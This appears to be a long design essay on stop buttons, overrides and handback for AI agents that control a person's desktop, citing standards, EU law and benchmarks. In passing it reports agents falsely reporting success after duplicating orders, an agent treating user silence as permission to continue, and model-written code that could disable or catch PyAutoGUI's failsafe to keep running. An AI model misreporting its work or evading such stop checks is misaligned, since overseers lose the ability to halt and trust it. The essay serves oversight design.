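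Marlow and colleagues' main example is a thread that takes a lock, computes a new value and releases the lock. If an interruption arrives after the thread takes the lock but before its cleanup code is ready, the lock stays taken and other threads may wait for it forever. Blocking interruptions until the cleanup code is ready prevents this, but a thread waiting for a lock inside a blocked section could then become impossible to interrupt. Marlow and colleagues therefore kept such waits interruptible until the thread gets the lock. Well-Typed notes that Haskell has since replaced "block" with "mask", and also offers a stronger version that blocks interruptions during these waits.

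The drag fits this pattern closely if the mouse button replaces the lock. The harness masks interruptions while it presses the button and records the starting point, which takes a few milliseconds. It unmasks them during the slow movement across the screen. If an override arrives then, the cleanup code masks interruptions again and cancels the drag. Waits for a page to load should stay interruptible throughout, because Claude can request a wait of up to 300 seconds.

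Masking should delay only the cleanup, never the gate. Otherwise, a bug in a masked section could keep the agent clicking while the person waits. An agent also needs to be able to resume a computation, but Marlow and colleagues' design for Haskell covers only abandoning one.

### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for the company's robot arms. The right-hand column of this table applies the categories to a computer-using agent.

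| Category | Machine | Computer-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power immediately | The operating system kills the harness or removes its ability to send input, with no cleanup |
| 1 | Stops in a controlled way, then cuts the power | The harness closes the gate, releases keys, cancels drags and programs, then gives up its ability to send input |
| 2 | Stops in a controlled way and keeps the power on | The harness closes the gate but keeps the task, the queue and the model's work ready to continue |

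A clear override calls for a category 1 stop. The short pause after an ambiguous touch is closer to category 2, since the agent may continue a second later. According to *Stop Category*, a guide by the sensor maker wenglor, machines may use categories 0 and 1 to shut down in an emergency but not category 2, which is only for changing the operating mode. The same restriction makes sense for agents, because a paused agent still has a queue of actions and permission to send them, and a single fault in the gate could restart it.

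Category 0 is only a fallback for a frozen harness, because killing the harness could leave Shift held down or an invoice mid-drag. A small separate watchdog program could give the harness one second to finish its cleanup, then kill it and release the keys on the list. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, says a risk assessment should determine which stop a machine needs. For an agent, that assessment would consider what the agent can do without the pointer. A program that is deleting files may justify an immediate kill, but half-entered text in a form does not.

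### The stop button in EU law

The European Union's AI Act will give the people who oversee a high-risk AI system a right to step in while it is running. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, they must be able to halt the system with a stop button or "a similar procedure", and the halt must leave it in a safe state. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for judgement about the design.

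The article does not define a safe state or mention a mouse or keyboard. It does not seem to require physical override, since a stop key such as Esc could qualify as a similar procedure. But it does require the system to halt in a safe state, and it would be hard to call the state safe if a control froze the agent with the Shift key down.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply, although the act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing the obligations for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a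 use listed in Annex III of the act, such as screening job applicants. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

Most desktop agents will probably fall outside the rule. An agent that orders paper is not high-risk merely because it can use a mouse, but the same software might be high-risk if a company used it to reject job applications. Systems on the market before the relevant date are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Even without such changes, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

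## Handing control back and resuming the task

When the woman with the purchase form takes the mouse, the agent still plans to type "A4 paper, 10 boxes" into the description field and click "Submit" in the corner of the window. During the three minutes she has control, she might drag the browser to the other half of the screen, leaving her chat window where the "Submit" button was. She might replace "station" with the right description herself, send the form, or find enough paper in a cupboard and decide not to order any. If the agent carried on from its last planned click, it would go wrong in all of these cases.

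A new screenshot would show that the window had moved or the text had changed. It might not show whether the form had been submitted, and it could not show that she had changed her mind. Zhou and colleagues warn that an agent on a person's own computer should not assume that it made every change itself. If she has cut the order to 5 boxes, an agent that mistook the 5 for its own typing error would change it back to 10.

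### The resume procedure

Handback, the return of control from the person to the agent, should start a procedure of six steps:

1. Keep the input gate closed until the person gives a handback signal.
2. Take a new screenshot and a new list of open windows, and send them to the model with the results of the cancelled requests.
3. Discard everything that refers to the old screen, including coordinates, references to buttons and fields, and any action the model chose before the override.
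4. Compare the new state with the last one the harness recorded.
5. Classify each unfinished action as done, not done or unknown.
6. Make a new plan, show the person its first action, and open the gate.

The comparison in step 4 works best if the harness has a record of what the task should change and what it should leave alone. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, describe a system called TaskVM that keeps such a record. It represents a task as a desired state, a set of facts to preserve, and the state observed on the screen. If someone postpones a briefing by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the announcement to the team must change, but a flight booking must not. The task is complete only if:

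S_observed ⊨ S_desired and S_observed ⊨ S_preserve

When something outside the task changes a value, TaskVM marks a conflict and asks the user to resolve it instead of overwriting the value. After an override, a harness could add every field the person edited to the set of values the agent must preserve. If the person had changed a quantity from 10 boxes to 5, the agent would then have to ask before changing it back.

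TaskVM leaves the final check to a separate model call, which sees fresh screenshots but not the acting model's reasoning. In a test on 36 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, TaskVM met all the requirements on 21 tasks, compared with 18 for the same model acting directly and 17 for a version that planned first. TaskVM's lead was small, and it took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent.

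### When a form may already have gone through

Suppose the harness delivers the click on "Submit" an instant before the woman takes the mouse. She has noticed that the delivery address is the old office, so she presses the browser's back button, corrects the address and hands control back. Browsers often restore a form's contents when someone goes back, so the new screenshot shows a complete form with a working "Submit" button, just as it would if the first click had never reached the supplier.

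| Unfinished action | Evidence after handback | Class | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the description | The field contains "A4 paper, 10 boxes" | Done | None |
| Submit the form | The form is open and there is no confirmation | Unknown | Look for an existing order |
| Copy the order number into a spreadsheet | The cell is empty | Not done | Wait until the order is settled |

The agent's next step depends on whether the interrupted action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The agent can safely repeat an idempotent action, such as setting a quantity to 10 or moving every invoice still in the old folder. If it presses a "+" button again or reruns a command that raises every price by 5%, it may apply the change twice. Clicking "Submit" twice may also produce two orders, so the agent has to check whether the first click placed an order before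 clicking again.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how well agents do this. Nine models worked with six simulated services, such as billing and email, through software tools instead of a screen. In many of the 25,930 runs, a request timed out and the agent had to decide whether to resend it. If the request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six frontier models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. If the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56%. Typically, the agent checked, found nothing and resent the request, and then both requests went through.

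Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Suppose the first request is either lost or takes effect after a delay δ, and the service's records take a further time λ to show the result. Until then, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that always completes the job within a time T when the request is lost must send it again by time T. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent also sends it again when the request is only delayed, and the supplier receives two orders.

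Waiting helps if there is a known limit on the delay. If a supplier processes every order within two minutes and its order page is at most three minutes out of date, a check five minutes after the click shows whether the order went through. When every delayed request in Li's tests took 90 seconds, a policy that assumed a two-minute limit produced the right number of effects in 99% of runs, compared with 39% without the policy. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy that assumed a one-hour limit did so in only 84% of runs.

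A better remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request. The service acts on each key at most once and returns the original result if the same key arrives again. When Li let every service accept keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. An agent that clicks through a web form usually can't add a key, so the website has to build one into the form.

The agents' duplication rate was also lower for requests they had no way to check, at 13%, compared with about 30% for requests they could look up but not protect with a key. When they couldn't check, frontier models usually asked a human operator. After an override, the person at the keyboard knows part of what happened, so the agent should ask whether she submitted the form herself. She can vouch only for her own click, so the agent should still look for an order. The agent's final report is poor evidence of whether it duplicated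 anything, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had.

Going back to a checkpoint, a saved state from before the trouble began, suits an agent with a machine to itself. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that can copy an agent's whole virtual machine, including browser tabs and typed text, so that a new agent can continue from there. On the woman's desktop, restoring an earlier state would erase her corrections and perhaps her chat message, and it would not cancel an order already on the supplier's computer. The most useful checkpoint on a shared desktop is a record of confirmed actions and field values to compare with the current screen.

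If two orders exist, the agent needs a compensating action, which counteracts an effect that it can't erase. It could cancel one order, but it should ask first, because cancelling the wrong one would send the paper to the old office. Yang and colleagues separate actions that can be compensated from those that are reversible, such as clearing a draft, and those that are irreversible, such as completing a payment. TaskVM plans its recovery only from actions in its own history, so it would protect the woman's address correction. It restored the required earlier state in 4 of 6 trials. The two other agents never restored it, but neither had a restore command.

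When the agent can't tell what happened to an interrupted action, it should not repeat it. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) describes a workspace for coding agents that never automatically reruns an interrupted command. The workspace also pastes a drafted instruction into the terminal without submitting it, because the terminal might be showing a login or an approval prompt.

### How the person signals a handback

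A button is the clearest signal for handing control back. Bytebot's *Takeover Mode* documentation describes a desktop agent that continues once the person clicks to release control. But people forget to click, and if someone leaves Bytebot's task view while in control, the task stays stuck in takeover mode. This can delay the task for hours, but it rarely does as much harm as an agent clicking in the wrong window.

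In Guo and colleagues' study, some web users took over to finish the task themselves. The harness should therefore offer "I have finished this" and "Stop the task" as well as "Continue".

An idle timer hands control back after a period without input, so no button is needed. ManualsHive's *VNC Operation Setting*, a copy of a manual for remote-control equipment, describes an older version for two people, only one of whom can operate the computer at a time. When input stops, control becomes neutral and goes to whoever acts first. This is reasonable between people because control stays neutral until someone wants it. But an agent may already have its next action ready, and would then take control as soon as the timer ran out.

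Suppose the woman stops to read the supplier's delivery terms. The 750 words fit on her large screen, so at 250 words a minute she reads for three minutes without touching anything. A 30-second timer would return control to the agent two and a half minutes too early, and the agent might navigate away from the page or submit the form. A four-minute timer would give her time to finish, but it would delay every real handback by four minutes and would still run out during a ten-minute phone call. No setting solves the problem, because a person produces no input whether they are reading or have left.

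A timer can still trigger a reminder that does not take the keyboard focus, or end the brief pause after an accidental touch, when nobody has clearly taken control. Similarly, Anthropic says that when Claude works in background windows on a Mac, it generally waits if the user is in the middle of typing. A wrong guess there does less harm because Claude isn't using the person's pointer or keyboard.

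AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that this OpenAI product, now withdrawn, could in some cases continue if the user did not answer its request for feedback. Treating silence as permission may be fine when the agent is choosing between two news articles, but a user who has just grabbed the mouse has already signalled that the agent should stop.

A timer can also end the session before a slow reader has finished. Browser Use's *Human in the loop* warns that its browser sessions end after 15 minutes of inactivity, and suggests sending the agent a small task such as "wait" to keep the session open. Someone checking a long contract would have to remember to do this.

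As a third option, the software can infer from the screen that the person has finished. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop*, a guide to browser automation, describes a script that waits for someone to sign in to GitHub. The script repeatedly checks a hidden part of the page that contains a username only after login. This works well because signing in has one definite result. It is harder to tell when the woman has finished correcting a purchase form, since she may fix the address and then turn to the quantity. The agent could use such an inference to offer to continue, but the gate should stay closed until she accepts.

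### What to record during a takeover

Bytebot and Cloudflare differ most in how much they pass back to the agent. During a takeover, Bytebot logs every click, drag, scroll and keystroke in the same format as the agent's own actions, with a screenshot of each. It also advises the person to explain each step in the chat. This log can show what the final screen doesn't, such as whether the woman clicked "Submit" herself.

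Cloudflare's structured handoff returns only the outcome to the script. The script sends instructions, such as "Please log in", and waits while the person works in the live browser. The person then selects "Done" or "Failed", with an optional reason for a failure. Cloudflare introduced this to replace hand-written code that checks the page. The script still has to read the result, because the completion event also arrives when the handoff times out. In Cloudflare's sample code, the handoff lasts ten minutes but the link to the browser expires after five, so a person who opens it after that may be unable to help.

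Bytebot's takeover begins with a button or a request for help, and Cloudflare's begins with a request from the script. Neither design detects physical override, but their methods of returning control would still work in a harness that does.

Bytebot's full record is a serious privacy risk because it can include passwords. Bytebot warns people not to enter anything they don't want in a screenshot, and it has a separate, unrecorded desktop view for logging in to accounts. But reaching a login page is one of the main reasons people take over from an agent mid-task. On a shared desktop, the record could also include a private message the woman answered while she had control.

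OpenAI keeps this information from the model. Its help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a secure form that sends the username and password directly to a browser that ChatGPT runs on a remote computer. The earlier product took no screenshots while the person was in control, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* quotes the company's reason, "because the model doesn't need it, and it's safer if it never sees it". The agent therefore had less information after a handback. It tried to continue from the earlier state of the task, but sometimes had to set up the run again or ask the user for help.

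A harness on a shared desktop could record much less, keeping the time and window of each input but no text or images. That would show that the woman clicked in the form's window after the agent clicked "Submit", which is enough to prompt the right question. The fresh screenshot should cover only the windows the task needs, since her private message may still be open beside the form.

### How well agents adapt and resume

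*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) introduces *InterruptBench*, which tests agents whose users change a request partway through. The benchmark is built from 165 web tasks on sites such as a shop, a map and a discussion forum. The user's message adds a requirement, revises a mistaken one or retracts an unnecessary one. By default, it arrives 60% of the way through the sequence of actions the agent took when it did the task without the message.

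The researchers measured the share of tasks each model had completed after a given number of further actions. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. The other models also made most of their progress in the first 10 actions. The table gives approximate success rates for added requirements and the average increase in output compared with runs without the message. A token is a word or part of a word.

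| Model | Success within 30 actions | Extra output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 1,699 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 186 |
| Qwen3 | 26% | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 89 |

The message changed the average number of actions by less than one, so the extra tokens came mostly from longer text. Failed tasks accounted for much of the increase. On tasks that Haiku failed both with and without the message, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens in the run with the message. A small increase did not indicate skill, since Qwen3 added the fewest tokens and completed only about a quarter of the tasks.

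Receiving the message mattered most for revisions, because agents that never received it almost always failed. Opus passed 50% within about 15 actions when it received the message. The message mattered less for retractions, because agents that kept following the unnecessary condition still often reached the right result.

A resuming agent has to check the page as well as the request. In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old place in the "From" field, then reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, the agent edited the field and had the site recalculate the route before answering.

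The interruptions in *InterruptBench* are only messages and leave every window and field unchanged, so the benchmark tests replanning but not recovery from a person's edits. The comparison runs also lacked information needed for the task, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the interruption from the difficulty of the task itself. The success rates are out of date because newer models have appeared since, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Li tested in September.

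In *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (October 2026), Liu, Cheng and colleagues tested agents on resuming a suspended task in simulated buildings. They gave each agent a series of objects or places to find and inserted a more urgent series partway through. The agent finished its current search, carried out the new series, and then resumed the old one from wherever it was standing. The researchers define resumption as recovering the agent's place in the series and locating the next target afresh, without returning to the old position or route. A desktop agent needs to do much the same when it discards its old coordinates but keeps its list of completed steps.

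In tests with one interruption, on a dataset that named the type of object to find, an existing system called MTU3D succeeded in 49.6% of all searches and 56.1% of first searches after resuming. The researchers' own system did slightly better overall (51.7%) but worse after resuming (49.0%), so an overall score can hide a weakness in resuming. On a harder dataset that described each target in detail, the two systems succeeded in only 23.0% and 31.4% of searches after resuming.

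A second interruption had no consistent effect. On the object-type dataset, the researchers' system's score fell from 53.8% on the first resumption to 38.7% on the second, but on another it rose from 44% to 66%.

Physical override is harder than the simulated task switching. The simulated agents could finish what they were doing before switching, and the simulator repeated the next instruction when they resumed. They had also carried out the inserted task themselves, whereas a desktop agent may have no record of what the person did.

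Agents may also fail to resume at all. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tested five voice agents whose instructions required them to continue after an interruption. On average, they resumed delivering an unfinished result 74% of the time after a pause, but only 49% after the user asked a question. Some also skipped information because they counted audio as heard once they had sent it, even if the user's device had not yet played it. A desktop harness can make the same mistake if it records a click as done when it has only sent it.

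### What the person needs on returning

The woman also has to resume her half-written chat message. Psychologists call the delay between returning to a task and taking the first action the resumption lag. Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, measured it in 96 students who were planning missions for simulated tanks. The computer interrupted each student 30 times with a radar task that lasted 30 to 45 seconds. After each interruption, students took an average of 3.8 seconds to make their first move, compared with 1.9 seconds between ordinary actions. A harness with a three-second idle timer could easily restart the agent while a person was still remembering what they had been doing.

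The students had a warning of two to eight seconds before each interruption. During the warning, some could still see the tank task, while others saw a blank screen. Seeing the task helped them resume faster, but the effect was statistically reliable only with the eight-second warning. Someone who grabs the mouse in alarm has no time to prepare, so they rely more on what the screen shows when they return to the task.

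The agent should therefore leave the person's windows and text cursor where they were. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, found that people had more trouble resuming a puzzle if the visual cues had changed during the interruption. Brudzinski, Ratwani and Trafton point to evidence that people also use their memory of where things were. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that people were slower to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. The interruptions they studied lasted up to a minute, and correcting an order form can take longer.

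Real work can take much longer to resume than these laboratory tasks. Hapuarachchi and Edwards cite a study of 10,000 recorded programming sessions in which programmers rarely resumed editing within a minute. They argue that a person returning to an agent's work needs to recover the goal, the relevant change and a sensible next action. A list of running agents with a status label does not provide this information, and in their own system the label "working" remained after an agent had finished. They have not yet tested whether their design helps other people. A harness can supply the same information in a short notice. For the purchase form, it might read: "Ordering 10 boxes of A4 paper. You changed the delivery address. 'Submit' clicked at 2:14, no order found yet. Next check at 2:19."

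## Agents with their own cursor or their own session

Most of the trouble with the purchase form arose because the woman and the agent shared one pointer and one keyboard focus. During 2026, many agents stopped needing the shared pointer or focus, so a harness can no longer treat her typing as a reason to stop.

### Separate cursors on the Mac, one pointer on Windows

OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced in April that Codex could click and type "with its own cursor" and that several agents could work on one Mac without interfering with the user's work in other applications. According to Vaughan's *Codex App Computer Use* (2026), each agent thread gets its own cursor.

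Claude followed in September with a background mode, which Gangwar (2026) reported on September 3 in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously*. The earlier version took direct control of the mouse, keyboard and screen, as Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* describes. The background mode is now the default on macOS 15 or later, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, though a "Full control" setting restores the earlier behavior.

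Claude asks for permission the first time in each session that a task requires it to take over the full screen. If the user agrees, Claude may do so again later in that session without asking. It generally waits while the user is typing, but it may mistake a pause to think for the end of the message.

When Codex's computer use came to Windows in May, users still had to give up the pointer, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use*. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Computer Use on Windows*, suggests following the task from a phone, running Codex in a virtual machine, or walking away until it finishes. Claude can also operate Windows applications, but Anthropic describes background work only for the Mac.

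OpenAI has since turned the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app. *Using your computer and browser*, its guide to computer use in that app, explains how to choose which applications ChatGPT may control but does not mention foreground or background work. GitHub (2026) added computer use to its Copilot agent on both systems in October, with approval for each application, and its announcement does not mention foreground or background work either.

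When an agent works in the background, the harness has to consider where the person's input lands. Suppose the woman makes 2,000 separate bursts of typing, clicking or pointer movement in a working day, and intends only one of them to stop the agent. If the harness ignores location, each burst has a 0.05% chance of being the override. That is below the 0.3% at which pausing became worthwhile in the earlier calculation, so the harness should carry on. But if five of the bursts, including the override, land in the agent's window, each of those five has a 20% chance of being the override, and the harness should pause.

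### From accessibility action to foreground input

Cua Driver is input software that developers can build into their own agents on macOS, Windows and Linux. It works in the background by default, including on Windows, so the limits on Codex and Claude there do not come from the operating system alone. Cua recommends trying four methods in order:

1. Accessibility action. The driver activates a button or fills a field through the interface that operating systems provide for assistive software such as screen readers.
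2. Background click. The driver sends a click to a position in the window, which the agent has chosen from a screenshot. The person's pointer stays where it is.
3. Browser tools. On a web page, the agent can act on the page's underlying structure without needing the focus.
4. Foreground input. The driver raises the window, delivers one action, and restores the application that was in front. Games and drawing programs such as Blender need this, as do applications that check whether they have the focus.

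After each action, the driver returns a report, which may recommend the next method. The report is "confirmed" only if the driver has read the change back through the accessibility interface. Other results include "partial", "refused" and "unverifiable". "Unverifiable" is common with web content and desktop programs built from it, because they can return a new value that they never applied. The driver might enter "A4 paper, 10 boxes" in the description field and read the same words back, while the supplier's page still treats the field as empty.

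An unverifiable click on "Submit" is more dangerous because the first attempt may have placed the order, and trying the next method would then place a second one. Cua tells agents to observe the screen again after any result short of "confirmed". Li's experiments with timed-out requests suggest this is not enough, since an agent that checks too early finds no order and sends another. For any action unsafe to repeat, the harness should block the next method until the agent has established what the first attempt did.

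Agents that use the driver still share one screen, keyboard and focus, so Cua allows native input (ordinary pointer and keyboard events) only one action at a time. Otherwise, one agent might raise a window to click in it just as another started typing, and the text would go into the wrong application.

This rule does not hold back the person's keystrokes. If the driver raises a window for 5 milliseconds while the woman types five characters a second, there is about a 2.5% chance that one of her letters lands there. If the driver does this 200 times while she is typing, about five letters will go to the wrong window. Waiting for a gap in her typing, as Claude does, would prevent most of these errors.

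The input gate has to cover every method, because an accessibility action can press "Submit" without any mouse event. A gate placed only where the driver admits native input could miss the first and third methods.

Accessibility actions also break some of the checks on human input. A harness can't test its detector by watching for its own clicks, because an accessibility action puts no click in the shared stream. The pointer rule fails too, because this agent never moves the pointer. Comparing the detector with the system's own count of hardware events still works.

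### A separate account and desktop

Windows can separate the person and the agent further. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes agent workspace, which gives each agent its own user account and runs it in a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so the agent can work while the person uses the main desktop. In December 2025, the workspace was still a preview for testers. It was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on.

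The separate account makes it much easier to tell who did what. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes Windows attributing everything that happens in the workspace to the agent's identity rather than the user's. On a shared desktop, the harness has to infer who acted from flags and tags on individual events.

When the agent has its own session, grabbing the mouse in alarm does nothing on the agent's desktop, because the mouse belongs to the user's session. The user first has to open a view of the agent's desktop or find a stop control. A click inside that view is almost certainly meant to intervene, so the harness can yield at the first event without measuring distance or duration. A rule that counts only physical input as human would be wrong here, because the user's click may arrive as injected input.

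The preview also had problems with sleep and shutdown. Microsoft lists as a known issue that Windows would not sleep while Copilot, its assistant, had an active conversation. A person who chose "Sleep" to stop the agent could therefore have left it running. Anyone who tried to shut down might see a warning that someone else was still using the PC. The workaround was to close the conversation or quit Copilot.

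Microsoft extends the same design to virtual computers in its cloud under the name Windows 365 for Agents. OpenAI's always-on agents also have their own cloud computers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). Microsoft's announcement does not describe how a person would watch a cloud session or take it over. To allow this, a service has to stream the agent's screen to the person and accept their input, as Bytebot does in its takeover mode.

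The input gate for such a session belongs on the remote computer. If it ran on the person's laptop, a lost connection would remove the stop control as well as the view of the remote screen. The remote computer should also keep the gate closed if the connection drops during a takeover, because the person has not handed control back.

### What the person and the agent still share

Separating the pointers leaves many other things in common. The table shows the usual position, which depends on how each product is set up.

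| Resource | Background window | Agent workspace | Cloud computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Keyboard focus | Separate until the agent needs the foreground | Separate | Separate |
| Clipboard | Shared | Normally separate | Normally separate |
| Files | Shared | Shared in some folders | Shared if synchronised |
| Website accounts | Shared if the agent uses the person's browser | Shared if the agent signs in as the person | Shared if the agent signs in as the person |
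| Online orders, mail and documents | Shared through the account | Shared through the account | Shared through the account |

In the Windows workspace, an agent can request read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Later preview builds prompt the user for consent by default. The agent can also use any folder that is open to every account on the machine.

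OpenAI advises people who want to keep using a browser while Codex works to have Codex use a different one. That separates the windows but not necessarily the accounts. If both browsers are signed in to the same account with a supplier, a person may add printer toner to the basket to compare prices, and an agent sent to order paper may then order the toner too. The browser built into the ChatGPT app keeps its own browser state, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, so it avoids this problem until someone signs in there with the same account.

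An action in one application can also affect another. Anthropic warns that if Claude clicks a link in a mail program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user hasn't given Claude permission to use Chrome. Claude's system can hide the Chrome window from the model but can't stop the link from opening.

A person and an agent can overwrite each other's changes to a shared document even when neither touches the other's window. Suppose a file in the Documents folder lists 10 boxes of paper at $6 each, totaling $60. At 2:00 the agent opens it in a word processor to add delivery dates. At 2:02 the woman opens the same file in a text editor, changes the order to 5 boxes and the total to $30, and saves it at 2:03. At 2:05 the agent saves the copy it opened at 2:00. The file now has the delivery dates, but it lists 10 boxes for $60 again.

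A harness that watched only the agent's window would have detected no human input. The agent workspace would not have helped if the woman had granted access to her documents. A fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, would help. The harness stores one when the agent opens the file and computes a new one before each save. At 2:05 the two codes differ, so the harness blocks the save and has the agent add its dates to the new version. If the word processor saves automatically, the agent can work on a copy, and the harness can make the same check before it merges the copy back.

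An online document that both can edit at once would preserve the woman's change, because each edit appears immediately in both windows. But the agent may still rely on the old number. Suppose it reads "10 boxes" at 2:00, and she then changes the order to 5. If the agent writes "Please approve $60" in a note to her manager at the top of the page at 2:05, the page will contain a request for $60 for boxes that cost $30. To prevent this, the agent has to reread any value its text depends on before writing.

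### This window, this task or every agent

When one person runs several agents, an override needs a scope. For OpenWork's Mac agent, described in *Work in desktop apps*, the scope depends on how the agent controls the computer. If it uses the mouse and keyboard, any input from the person pauses the session, and so does switching to another application. If it uses accessibility controls and leaves the pointer free, only input in the application it is operating pauses the session. Only the person can resume the session, from a floating panel that shows the application and window in use.

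OpenWork's rule covers a whole application, so if a user writes a letter in one TextEdit window while the agent edits a list in another, the user's typing pauses the agent. A rule limited to the agent's window would prevent this unnecessary pause.

That narrower rule works well for detecting an override, but it is too limited for deciding what to stop. If the woman clicks "Cancel" on the purchase form and the harness freezes only that window, the agent might order the same paper by email. Input in the agent's window should pause the whole task, including its other windows and any commands it has started. The harness should also pause other agents that are editing the same document, but an agent doing unrelated work, such as renaming photographs, can continue.

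Sometimes the person can't tell which task to stop. If three agents are running and files begin to vanish from a folder, finding the agent responsible could take as long as the minute it might take to restart all three, and it would keep deleting files in the meantime. The person therefore needs one control that stops every agent at once. OpenWork has a button that stops all its own computer-use sessions, but someone who also has Claude and Codex open would have to stop those separately.

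The operating system is better placed to provide a common stop control for different agents. Separate accounts like those in the agent workspace would make this easier, because Windows could end every program running under an agent's account without closing the person's own. This would not stop an agent on a cloud computer, which would need a stop command from its own service.

The scope of a stop should also include how long it lasts. OpenWork's *Use desktop apps*, another version of the company's instructions, describes a "Stop" button that ends the current task, but a new message can start another task without asking for access again. That is convenient after a small mistake, but after a stop that covers every agent, the user should have to hand back control for each task separately. Otherwise, the first message might restart the agent that was deleting files.

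### Fewer collisions, but less to see

Background control should greatly reduce collisions and false yields. In Cua's own tests, a background action passes only if it has the intended effect and leaves the focus, window order, real pointer and frontmost application unchanged. A correct refusal also passes.

The person sees less of the work, though. OpenAI tells Codex users to cancel a task if the agent starts using the wrong window, but they have to notice the mistake first. An agent moving the user's pointer is hard to miss, but one working in a covered window might start ordering the wrong paper at 2:05 and go unnoticed until 2:40. At one action every six seconds, it would take 350 more actions in those 35 minutes.

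Whether an agent should work out of sight depends on the task. Suppose it makes one serious mistake in 50 hours of work, and repairing it takes 10 minutes if the user notices at once but three hours if she finds it later. Working out of sight then adds 170 minutes of repair in 50 hours, or about 3.4 minutes an hour. Background control will usually save more time than that, especially compared with an agent that takes over the whole desktop. If the late repair would take 30 hours, the added time rises to about 36 minutes an hour, and it makes sense to keep the agent's window in view.

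Background control also removes the stopping gesture that users don't have to be taught. Someone who sees their pointer move by itself will reach for the mouse, but an agent with a separate cursor doesn't move the user's pointer. A floating panel with a stop button partly replaces this gesture, provided it stays visible when the agent's window does not. Cua Driver also draws a cursor on the screen for the agent, and a harness could treat a click on that cursor as an override and stop the agent.

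## How faster agents and absent supervisors change the interrupt

An agent that works out of sight can make a mistake long before anyone reaches for a stop control. The damage then depends on how fast the agent acts and how long the person and the harness take to respond:

actions completed = action rate × (time to notice + time to reach the controls + detection time + gate time)

In this table, the person takes 1.5 seconds to notice the problem and get a hand to the mouse. The harness then takes 0.05 seconds to detect the touch and close the input gate.

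| Action rate | Actions before the touch | Actions after the touch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 a second | 0.45 | 0.015 | About half an action |
| 2 a second | 3 | 0.1 | About 3 |
| 20 a second | 30 | 1 | 31 |

If an agent takes 20 actions a second, a harness that responded instantly would prevent one more action, while a person who noticed the problem half a second sooner would prevent ten. A hard interrupt limits only the damage done after the person touches an input device.

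The 1.5-second figure also depends on the person already watching. If she is away from her desk for ten minutes, even an agent taking 0.3 actions a second completes 180, and a better detector would not reduce that number.

### Checks inside a program

A program that the model has written can perform 20 actions a second, but few agents reach that rate when the model chooses each click. Across eight models, Zhou and colleagues found that using OpenGCUA's full design, which also allows shell commands, took an average of 53.0% fewer model calls per task than using batches of clicks and keystrokes, and raised the average score from 45.3 to 64.9 out of 100. They counted calls, not time, so the agents did not necessarily finish in half the time.

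Shell access probably explains much of the drop, because models that wrote programs made only 14.8% fewer calls than models that could already mix shell commands into their batches. Whatever the cause, a harness that checks for an override only between model calls has fewer chances to stop the same amount of work.

The gaps between those chances can be long. The benchmark version of OpenGCUA lets a program run for up to 300 seconds and pauses for half a second after each call that moves the pointer or types, so one program has time for about 600 such calls. If a person grabs the mouse ten seconds in and the harness checks only when the program ends, the gate time can reach 290 seconds, and the program can make up to 580 more calls.

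PyAutoGUI, the Python library that makes these calls, has its own check. If the user pushes the pointer into a corner of the screen, the next call raises an error, which normally ends the program. By default, the library waits a tenth of a second after each call to give the user time to reach the corner.

However, this check runs inside the program it has to stop. The model's code could switch it off with one line, or catch the error and carry on. Automate the Boring Stuff, a programming textbook, adds that instructions outside the library get no such delay. A program could therefore delete 1,000 files between two clicks while the pointer sat in the corner.

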